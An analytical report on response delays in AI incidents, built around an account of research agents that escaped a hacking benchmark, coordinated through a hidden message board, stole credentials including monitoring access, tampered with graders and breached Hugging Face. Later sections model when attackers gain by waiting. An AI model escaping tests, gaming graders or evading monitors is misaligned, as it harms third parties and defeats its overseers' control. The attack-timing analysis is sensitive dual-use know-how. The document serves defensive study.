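A safety test can itself cause an incident, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The harm from such an incident, or from the theft or misuse of a model, continues until somebody stops it. Schwartau's formula divides this period into detection and response, but response includes recognising that an alert matters, getting a decision from someone with authority, containing the danger, telling the people affected and eventually publishing an account.

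These jobs can overlap. A company can warn its customers during an attack, and it can disrupt an attack by accident, without understanding it.

### What makes each part slow

Detection is slow when monitoring doesn't cover the activity that leads to an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, before July 2026, the company had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. Intruders may also disguise their activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own investigation, reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had scrambled their traffic.

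Staff are slow to recognize a serious alert when it looks like all the others. SANS, which trains security staff, noted that the early probing consisted of weak signals, each too minor to escalate. If a company's staff investigate only events that score at least 7 out of 10, they will miss an intruder who in one night sets off a hundred events that score 2, even though that may be more worrying than a single 7. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the intruder but give the staff too many trivial alerts to investigate.

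The person who understands an alert may not be allowed to act on it, like the engineers in the database example who had to wait for a manager. Companies have such rules because stopping a test wastes computing time and suspending a model cuts off paying customers. If several teams share responsibility, each may also assume another will decide.

Containment takes longer the further an intruder has spread, because responders have to find every account, password and copy of a program that the intruder could use to return. They may also delay containment on purpose, since switching off a machine can destroy evidence and shows the intruder that somebody has noticed.

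A company has to identify the affected people before it can notify them, and its lawyers may want a full explanation first. The public report usually comes last, because investigators have to reconstruct what happened and vendors may need time to fix the flaws it describes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested several research models as agents that could run programs on its computers. One of these models, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and they searched other companies' systems for the answers.

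The timeline below comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). All times are UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. Others later use it as a message board. |
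| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices the message board and some of the internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads Artifactory and knocks it out. |
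| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, takes Artifactory offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents have internet access again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first secrets from Hugging Face's production servers. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action at Hugging Face, whose staff have cut off network access. |
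| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

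This incident shows how much time an attacker might get by planning to act when staff would be slow to respond. The agents were trying to get test answers, and neither company's account gives any sign that they chose their timing this way.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices the activity, about 26 May | First secrets taken from Hugging Face | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue | First secrets taken | 14 days |
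| First secrets taken | Last action at Hugging Face | 2 days 10 hours |
| First secrets taken | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | First tests stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI's disclosure | 5 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure | Technical report | 36 days |

Other accounts give longer durations because they count from an earlier event. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, starting with actions on outside systems on 9 July, and the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

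### Where OpenAI lost the time

OpenAI had detected the agents' behaviour weeks before the breach, but the people who could have acted on it either didn't know about it or didn't think it was serious. The internal team saw the message board in late May, and the on-call staff saw it again on 27 June. When Artifactory failed in July, the people leading the response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

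The advice of 27 June was an easy mistake to make. ExploitGym tests hacking, so staff expected to see hacking, and a model's scan of the network could have looked like an attempt at the task that went too far. For the same reason, a hacking test would be a good place for a human intruder to hide.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

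On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a compromised server. They rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, which also happened to wipe the message board. But two days later they resumed testing with models that had learned to look for such routes, and those models found new ones within about a day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had started training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, while the earlier agents' messages were still available to it.

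On 19 July, staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests. At 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. During the five-hour delay, they also gained full control of one of the underlying machines. A faster decision would have prevented this, but it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

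Cleanup took even longer. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July, 64 days after the internal team first noticed something in May.

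### How the two companies found each other

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July to ask it to revoke Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder had used them. According to Willison, this is how OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name, but if it had asked OpenAI about the server earlier, OpenAI might have examined its tests sooner.

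Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its systems almost six days before OpenAI received an alert. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had entered on Saturday, so a day or more of the weekend probably passed before anyone realised what was happening. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time.

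The safeguards on US models then delayed the investigation. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and wanted AI models to read the attack commands and reconstruct what the agents had done. According to noze, Claude Opus and Fable blocked the material.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It said the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, but did not say how much time it lost by trying the other models first. The delay seems to have affected the investigation more than the containment. But in another incident, responders might need such an analysis to learn which machines to disconnect, and a refusal would then give the intruder more time.

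Outsiders have examined only part of OpenAI's response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the slow start on 19 July, which matter most for judging the response. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

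### A response while people misuse the model

Human attackers can react to a response while it is still under way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

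Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. An account identified on the tenth day could therefore have remained usable for all ten days, even though Anthropic already knew about the campaign.

If a company bans a group's accounts one by one, the first ban alerts the group, which can then move to accounts the company has not yet connected to it. Waiting to ban them all at once would avoid this, but every account would keep working in the meantime. If the accounts are attacking a hospital, it seems better to ban the known ones immediately and accept a messier investigation. A longer wait is easier to justify if the accounts are only collecting public information.

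Zeale's *Chinese-backed hackers used AI to run largely automated cyberattack* reported that the public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic first noticed it. Anthropic contacted affected organisations during its investigation, so the victims may have learned of it sooner.

### Legal reporting clocks

Several laws and codes now set deadlines for reporting incidents.

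| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer learns of a safety incident | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, and open to signatories since 2025 |
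| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer becomes aware of a flaw under active attack or a severe incident affecting its product's security | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026 |

The code of practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

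These deadlines would have made little difference in July. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the first day and the public on the second.

It isn't clear whether SB 53 covered the incident. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with outputs or message logs to fool automated graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers.

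All four clocks start once the company knows something, so they do not limit how long it takes to notice or understand an incident. In OpenAI's case, 54 days passed between the sighting on 26 May and the alert on 19 July. A 15-day clock starting on the day of the sighting would have expired on 10 June, a month before the breach. But a message board and some forbidden web requests would not obviously have counted as a reportable incident.

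The wording of a law can add to the delay. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw counts as under active attack if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about one of the flaws on 6 July, before the Act's reporting duty applied. If this happened now, JFrog might have to decide within 24 hours whether an AI agent cheating on a test is a malicious actor.

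A duty to report an incident also does not contain it by itself. If OpenAI had faced a 24-hour deadline from the alert of 19 July, it could have reported on time at noon the next day with every test still running. Someone at the company would still have had to order the tests stopped, or an authority with the power to intervene would have had to decide separately to stop them.

Reporting can still shorten later delays. An agency that receives similar reports from two companies may connect them sooner than the companies would, and it can warn others. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, who may be able to protect themselves. A company that has to report within 24 hours has a reason to keep someone on duty at night who can recognise an incident.

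### Authority agreed in advance

After the incident, OpenAI began paging responders at any hour for the most severe alerts. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is therefore to pause, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, so a pause should come within an hour. If the 19 July alert had been handled on this schedule, the tests would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

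The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because it covers only the most severe alerts and staff considered that day's alert minor. OpenAI is still developing criteria for severity. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

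OpenAI also plans to specify who can approve a restart. This could matter as much as the power to stop, since the tests that led to the breach had resumed on 7 July after a two-day interruption. A restart rule might require someone to explain what caused the problem, or at least show that the same models can no longer get out.

In a separate case, OpenAI was able to stop a model when staff recognised the danger. On 20 July it said it had paused a pre-release model that escaped from its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

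The harm from using this authority depends on what is stopped. Pausing one internal test may waste a few hours of computing, while suspending a popular model could interrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that have no substitute ready. So it makes sense to let an on-call engineer stop a test or block an account, but to require a more senior person, available at all hours, to suspend a whole product. Engineers also need to know that stopping a test in good faith won't damage their careers if the alarm turns out to be false, or they won't use the authority.

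Responding late to an incident can cause more expense and delay than responding early. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for successful work, on its latest models intended for release, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

### Rehearsals and night cover

A rehearsal can reveal that a shutdown procedure misses some copies of a model. OpenAI could order its staff to shut down every copy of a chosen research model and then search for any still running. Such a drill before July might have revealed that the company had no quick way to find every copy. That problem would explain the version that turned up on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop all tests of a given type at once.

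Talking through a shutdown around a table disrupts much less work than carrying one out, and it can settle who makes which decision. Testing whether the tools work requires a live drill, which stops real work. Companies could limit the disruption by running live drills on a small group of machines and doing a full shutdown only once or twice a year.

A company could also prepare for the trouble Hugging Face had with American models by giving an old attack log to the AI model it plans to use in an emergency and seeing whether the model refuses to read it. Hugging Face recommends that companies have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers. SANS likewise advises against relying on requests to a provider for exceptions. The hardware is expensive, so small companies might have to share it or hire a security firm that has it.

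Night and weekend staffing may have affected response times in July, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, the last at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. OpenAI has not said where its on-call staff were or whether the hour slowed them. Hugging Face now pages someone about a serious alert within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that it had found a weakness in its weekend cover.

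Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least

168 / 40 = 4.2

full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them. If the company wants a security specialist and someone who understands AI misbehaviour, it needs at least 8.4, before allowing for holidays and illness. Having people on call at home costs less but adds the time they take to wake up, log in and understand the alert. A large AI developer can easily afford the full version. A small company that builds products on someone else's model probably can't, and its best option may be a provider that can stop the model on its behalf.

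### Warning others before the cause is known

Hugging Face published its warning three days after cutting off the intruder. It did not yet know which model was responsible and was still checking whether the intruder had taken customers' data. It told users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

Warning users once an attack is under way reveals little to attackers, but the intruder can still learn from the warning that somebody has noticed. This is a reason to cut off access before warning users if doing so takes only hours. The company may also get facts wrong in the warning and have to correct them, and users who replace their tokens unnecessarily may ignore the next warning.

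OpenAI missed an earlier chance to give such a warning. On 26 May, its agents used Hugging Face tokens that other people had accidentally made public, and created a repository. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in. But if it had told Hugging Face at the time, Hugging Face might have searched for other exposed tokens and revoked them. In July the agents found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on the site. A warning in May would have required someone at OpenAI to notice the activity and report it, which did not happen even within the company.

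### False alarms and provoked shutdowns

If pausing costs C, a real incident would cause avoidable harm H, and the chance that an alert is real is p, then pausing is worthwhile when

p × H > C

or when p is greater than C/H.

In a hypothetical example, pausing one test costs $1,000 and a real incident causes $1 million in avoidable harm. Staff should then pause the test if the chance of a real incident is above 0.1%. If the response were instead to suspend a hosted model for a few hours, at a cost of $500,000, the chance would need to be above 50%.

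Real incidents are rare, so most alerts will be false even if the monitor is good. A monitor might check a million test runs a month, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Given the figures above, it would still be worth pausing every flagged run, but not suspending a product over a single alert.

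If each of the monitor's alerts took 30 minutes to check, staff would also spend about 500 hours a month on them, roughly the working time of three people. They would almost always conclude that nothing was wrong. After a few months of this, a tired responder might dismiss a real alert within seconds. The 30-minute rule does not prevent that, because it allows staff to continue as soon as they decide an alert is false.

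SANS suggests planting decoys, such as fake passwords that no legitimate program would use. An alert from a decoy is much more likely to be real than other alerts, so staff can act on it faster. But somebody has to set up and maintain the decoys, and a model under test might innocently use one if nothing indicates that it is off limits.

OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, and it is already working on a way to end tests when the people it pages do not answer. Automatic shutdowns would remove the wait for a decision, but they would also let attackers cause outages by setting off alerts. If suspicious requests could suspend a hosted model for 30 minutes, someone who sent them once an hour could keep it offline half the time. Business rivals, extortionists and hostile governments might have reason to do this.

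An attacker could also provoke a shutdown to weaken the victim's defences. A company that uses a hosted model to sort its security alerts would lose that help just as the attacker tried to break in. Repeated false alarms could also weaken defences, though more slowly, if managers got tired of the interruptions and raised the threshold for a shutdown.

The agents stole monitoring credentials on 19 July. An intruder with such credentials might also be able to silence an alarm or set one off, depending on what the credentials permit. OpenAI has not reported that the agents did either.

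The safest shutdowns to automate are therefore those that outsiders can't trigger and customers wouldn't notice, such as ending a single internal test. For a hosted model, an automatic system could block the account that sent the suspicious requests and leave the model running for everyone else until a person decides whether to shut it down. An attacker with many accounts could keep working despite these blocks for a while, as the group that misused Claude Code may have done. But an attacker who wanted to take the whole service offline would have to deceive the person on duty as well as the monitor.

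## When an attacker gains by waiting

Someone with a working attack can use it at once or save it. Waiting may let them attack on a night when nobody is on duty, or during a crisis in which stolen information is worth more. But it also gives other people time to find and fix the flaw.

### Saving an attack for higher stakes

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for choosing between attacking now and waiting. The attacker has a secret way into a target's computers. It knows what is at stake today, but only how likely various stakes are in the future. A government, for example, might expect a war with a rival at some point without knowing the year. The attacker chooses a threshold, T, and attacks whenever the stakes reach it.

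The result depends on these quantities:

- S, or stealth, is the chance that the method will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- P, or persistence, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
- w is the discount on future gains. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.
- p is the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year.
- G is the average of the stakes in the years when they do.

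The value of the method to its owner is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first half covers the years in which the attacker strikes, collects G and may be able to strike again. The second half covers the years of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.2. The table gives V for each threshold.

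| Attack when the roll is at least | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (attack at once) | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 4.92 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.41 |
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.34 |

When P is 0.9, the best plan is to wait for a roll of 4 or higher, which is worth 16% more than attacking at once. On a roll of 3, attacking brings 3 now plus 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.95 = 0.89 in expected later use, for a total of 3.89, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.95 = 4.01. When P is 0.3, waiting is worth only 1.15, and the best plan is to attack even on a roll of 1. With these values of w and S, attacking at once is the best plan when P is below about 0.46.

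Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence. An attacker who can probably reuse a method loses little by using it now. With persistence (P) at 0.8, Axelrod and Iliev found that the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth (S) rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

An attacker also gains more by waiting when the stakes vary widely. A thief who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same in any week, so has no reason to wait. For governments, a few events are worth far more than the rest. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with P = 0.9 should wait for stakes of at least 16, which raises the value of the method from 12.8 to 20. With P = 0.3, even the best plan, which is to skip only the years worth 1, improves on immediate use by less than 1%.

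### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four historical cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low, and it went undetected for 17 months, so its stealth was high. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could.

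Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco soon after Stuxnet came to light. The attack was much easier to notice than Stuxnet. It reached 30,000 workstations, and the clean-up was finished within four days. Low stealth is a reason to wait, but Iran presumably wanted to show quickly that it could retaliate. China carried out routine industrial spying when little was at stake, which Axelrod and Iliev explain by low persistence or high stealth.

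The last case comes from trade. In September 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days. But other countries then invested in their own production, and China could not make the same threat again. The threat would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it, so by the model's logic China acted too early.

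These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured S, P or the stakes, and Axelrod and Iliev estimated them already knowing what had happened. They can attribute an early attack to low persistence, high stealth or high stakes, so there are few attacks the model could not explain. They treat the one clear mismatch, over rare earths, as China's mistake. In a video about the work, *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, Axelrod (2014) called it an effort to begin to make "a small step".

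### What faster rediscovery changes

High persistence was a reasonable assumption in 2014. Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other researchers had independently found only 3–5% of the flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. They predicted that if people searched harder for flaws, persistence would fall and attackers would wait less before using the flaws they knew about.

AI models have made searching for flaws much easier. At the rate of the PHP case, one rediscovery in 60 days, a flaw has a 0.2% chance of going a year without anyone else finding it. Even if the fix and its installation take another 122 days after a rediscovery, as in the earlier example of a 90-day repair, the chance that the flaw still works after a year is under 2%. An attacker who finds such a flaw has little reason to save it for a war that may be years away.

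An attacker who is ready on Wednesday and waits until Saturday runs a 5% risk that somebody else finds the flaw in those three days. The wait is worthwhile if a weekend attack is likely to bring in at least 5% more. At the much faster rediscovery rate of the online-shop payment bug, the risk is 51%, and a Saturday attack would have to be about twice as profitable. Fast rediscovery therefore makes it a bad idea to stockpile flaws for years, but an attacker can still gain by waiting a few days for a gap in the defenders' schedule.

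This helps defenders in a crisis, because governments with fewer saved-up flaws can launch fewer surprise attacks. But it also gives governments and other attackers more reason to use each new flaw quickly, including on targets they would once have considered too minor.

An attacker who knows when an embargo ends can plan a short wait more precisely. Suppose a flaw will work for four more weeks and can be used only once, and a new die roll each week sets how much an attack would gain. The attacker should hold out for a 5 or 6 in the first two weeks, accept a 4 or higher in the third, and accept any roll in the last. This plan averages 4.94, which is 41% more than the 3.5 average from attacking in the first week whatever the roll. Real flaws keep working against people who have not installed the fix, so their usefulness ends less abruptly than in this example.

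### Resets on a known date

That calculation assumes the defenders do nothing until the flaw is fixed. But many defenders act on a schedule, for example by changing passwords every month in case somebody has stolen one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete to control the same thing, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, but each finds out about the other's moves only by making a move. A player's score is the share of time they are in control minus a penalty for the moves they make.

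Suppose a company resets a password at midnight every 30 days and an intruder knows the dates. If the intruder steals the new password an hour after each reset, the company has sole control for one hour in every 720.

The company could choose the dates at random instead. In the version that van Dijk and colleagues analysed, the chance of a reset is the same every day, however long ago the last one was. (The gaps between resets then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution.) Knowing the date of the last reset no longer helps the intruder to predict the next. If resets come every 1/λ days on average and the intruder attacks every δ days, the intruder's share of the time is

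(1 − e^(−λδ)) / (λδ)

If both are 30 days, this is 63%. The intruder can raise it to 85% by attacking every 10 days, but that takes three times as many attacks and creates three times as many chances of getting caught.

Random resets also have a drawback. If the intruder has no way of learning the dates, evenly spaced resets protect the company better.

| Resets | Intruder's share if the dates can be learned | Intruder's share if they can't |
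|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | Almost 100% | 50% |
| At random, every 30 days on average | 63% | 63% |

Random dates do worse in the last column because they are unevenly spaced. A reset two days after the previous one achieves little, while an 80-day gap lets an intruder keep access for a long time. On these figures, a company should randomise if it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that the intruder knows the schedule. That threshold is easy to reach, because an intruder who loses access on the first of the month three times in a row can work out the schedule. *QFlip* (2019) describes a player that learns from experience when to move.

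A compromise is to wait a fixed time after each reset and then add a random delay. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, this improved the defender's score by 15% to 140% compared with purely random dates, depending on how much each move lowered each side's score. The fixed wait also spares staff from changing a password twice in a week.

In the game, an intruder does not notice a reset until the next attack, but in practice somebody with a stolen password can try to log in every morning. If getting back in is easy, random reset dates keep the intruder out for at most a day or so each time. The company needs to make those attempts risky, for instance by investigating failed logins. The game also measures success by time in control, which fits an intruder who wants to read a company's mail month after month. But a thief who needs six hours to copy a model's weights gains little by staying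 longer, and a reset on any schedule will probably come too late to prevent the theft.

### Resetting often enough to make attacks unprofitable

If resets are cheap, the defender may not need to hide when they happen. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues imagine a company that protects its documents with 10,000 cryptographic keys. Stealing all of them costs an attacker $10,000. Each stolen key brings in about $4 a year, so the attacker needs about three months to recover the $10,000. If the company changes its keys slightly more often than every three months, even an attacker who knows the exact dates loses money.

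Changing a key costs $1 in this example, so the company spends about $4 per key each year to avoid a loss of $200. These figures are rough estimates for a thief who sells documents in bulk. A foreign intelligence service might pay far more than $10,000 for one particular document, and a poor average return would not make it give up.

### Account reviews, key changes and repeat evaluations

Account reviews are a good candidate for random dates. Suppose an AI developer checks once a quarter who has access to its model weights. An insider who knows the date can create an extra account the day after a review and delete it the day before the next, and no review will find it. If reviews came at random, every 90 days on average, an account that existed for 60 days would have a 49% chance of being present during a review, and one that existed for 10 days would have an 11% chance. The insider might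 still learn the date from a colleague, so as few people as possible should know it. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extended FlipIt to cover insiders, but its players still move at regular intervals after a random start.

Software can easily change keys at random times, but changing them more frequently is often better. A key that expires after an hour is useful to a thief for at most an hour, even if the thief knows the exact schedule.

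Bowers and colleagues call the common practice of making people change their memorized passwords every 90 days a poor strategy and recommend random intervals. But an unexpected demand for a new password looks a lot like a phishing email, and a company that sends such demands may teach its staff to obey the fake ones too.

Bowers and colleagues also apply the game to cloud storage. A provider might promise to keep a customer's files on fast, expensive equipment and then move them to cheaper equipment between inspections. Checks on a known date would miss this. They recommend unpredictable spot checks, ideally ones the provider can't tell apart from normal requests.

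The same approach would work for hosted AI models. An evaluator could open ordinary customer accounts and repeat some of the pre-release tests at random times. The developer could not then tighten its filters for a known test day and loosen them afterwards. The model would also have fewer outside cues that it was being tested, although it might still recognise a test from the questions. The developer would have to agree in advance not to ban the evaluator's accounts.

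An inspection inside a company, like METR's, can't be much of a surprise because the inspectors need accounts, documents and staff to answer questions. But they could choose at random which past weeks of records to examine. A developer would then gain little by pausing risky work just before the inspection, provided its records were honest.

### Where random dates do harm

Some schedules, such as Project Zero's 90-day deadline, are useful because vendors can plan towards them, and companies that have to release a fix together need an exact date. If Project Zero drew each deadline at random from the same kind of distribution as in the password example, with an average of 90 days, it would publish 28% of flaws within the first 30 days, when many would still have no fix. Another 26% would stay secret for more than 120 days.

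Random release dates can cause similar problems. Administrators who know when patches will arrive can schedule staff to test and install them. A random date might fall on a Saturday night, when attackers could start studying the patch while most administrators were asleep. A company that launched a new AI model on a random day might likewise have its safety staff away when the first jailbreaks appeared. In these cases it is better to choose a sensible date and keep it from outsiders for as long as possible.

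Staff's personal lives and employers' budgets also limit when defenders are at work. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* points out that a security officer has to fit into the working routine of the business, while an attacker can act in the middle of the night. Weekends come at fixed times, but a company can pay someone to work through them.

### Weekends and holidays

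Attackers may prefer weekends and holidays because the response could be slower and they could have more to gain. In Fortune's *Why company hacks tend to happen over holiday weekends* (2021), James McQuiggan of the training company KnowBe4 said attackers know that organisations are running with skeleton crews. Demi Ben-Ari of the security firm Panorays added that victims may pay a ransom quickly to avoid losing a whole weekend's business.

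The main official warning is CISA and the FBI's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021). It describes three attacks from that year. The first shut down an energy company for a week around Mother's Day, the second stopped meat production in the United States and Australia over the Memorial Day weekend, and the third spread from an IT supplier to hundreds of organisations over the Fourth of July. The agencies had no specific intelligence about the coming Labor Day weekend. The White House's *CISA and FBI Urge Organizations to Remain Vigilant to Ransomware Threats* (2021) confirmed that they based the warning on the timing of earlier attacks.

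Three attacks are weak evidence of a pattern. The FBI received 2,084 ransomware complaints between January and July 2021. If the attacks behind them had been spread evenly across the week, about 595 would have happened on a Saturday or Sunday. The three attacks were all very damaging and all came at holiday weekends, which is more suggestive, but the agencies chose them to illustrate a danger they already suspected.

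Security companies report larger numbers, but these are not necessarily evidence that attackers choose their hours. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks* cites a Darktrace analysis in which 76% of ransomware attacks came after hours or at weekends. Attacks at random times would produce the same figure, because a 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76%, outside work.

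A survey by another security company, Semperis, seems more convincing. IAPP's *Thought for the week* reports that 52% of the ransomware victims in the survey said attacks had come at a weekend or holiday. Such days make up about 31% of the year. However, some companies suffer several attacks. If each victim had been hit twice and answered yes when either attack fell on a day off, random timing would give

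1 − 0.69² = 52%

The summary does not make clear how respondents counted repeated attacks. The survey is better evidence of attackers' opportunity, since 78% of respondents had cut their security operations centre's staff by at least half on those days.

There is little academic evidence on how attackers time their attacks. Hoffman (2024), *An Evidence-Based Investigation on The Offending Behaviors of Website Defacers*, describes its chapter on holidays as the first study of how they affect the frequency of website defacement. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found that companies received far more malicious files during working hours than outside them. The paper suggests that malware an employee must open works best when employees are at their desks, while attacks on software flaws may work better at weekends. This is plausible, but the claim about weekends comes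 from other reports, not the paper's own data.

Other attackers choose their timing based on what the victim's customers are doing. In Cloudflare's data for December 2011, attempts to knock websites offline peaked just before and just after Christmas, with a lull in between. Shops have the most to lose during the sales on either side of the holiday, so these attackers may have timed their attacks to the sales rather than to staff absences. Prince, in *Do Hackers Take the Holidays Off?*, looked at a wider range of threats to Cloudflare's customers and concluded that whether hackers take a holiday off depends on the holiday.

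The most recent figures are weak evidence to the contrary. Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026) reports that ransomware gangs named 228 victims in the week of Thanksgiving 2026, down from 303 the week before. But gangs usually name victims after an attack, to pressure them, so there could still have been many break-ins that week.

Attacks like those in CISA's warning are also hard to date, because intruders may spend a long time inside a network before they lock the files. A gang could happen to break in on a Tuesday and then choose to lock the files on a Saturday. Statistics based on the date of the break-in would miss that choice, while those based on the date of the ransom demand would not show how the gang got in.

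Weekend cover is worth having even if attackers don't deliberately choose weekends. CISA recommends naming security staff who will be on call over weekends and holidays.

### Patch days

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Malwarebytes' *Patch Tuesdays* describes "Exploit Wednesday", when attackers use new zero-days while companies are still testing the patches. An attacker who strikes just after a patch day could have a month before the next scheduled release, unless Microsoft issues an emergency fix.

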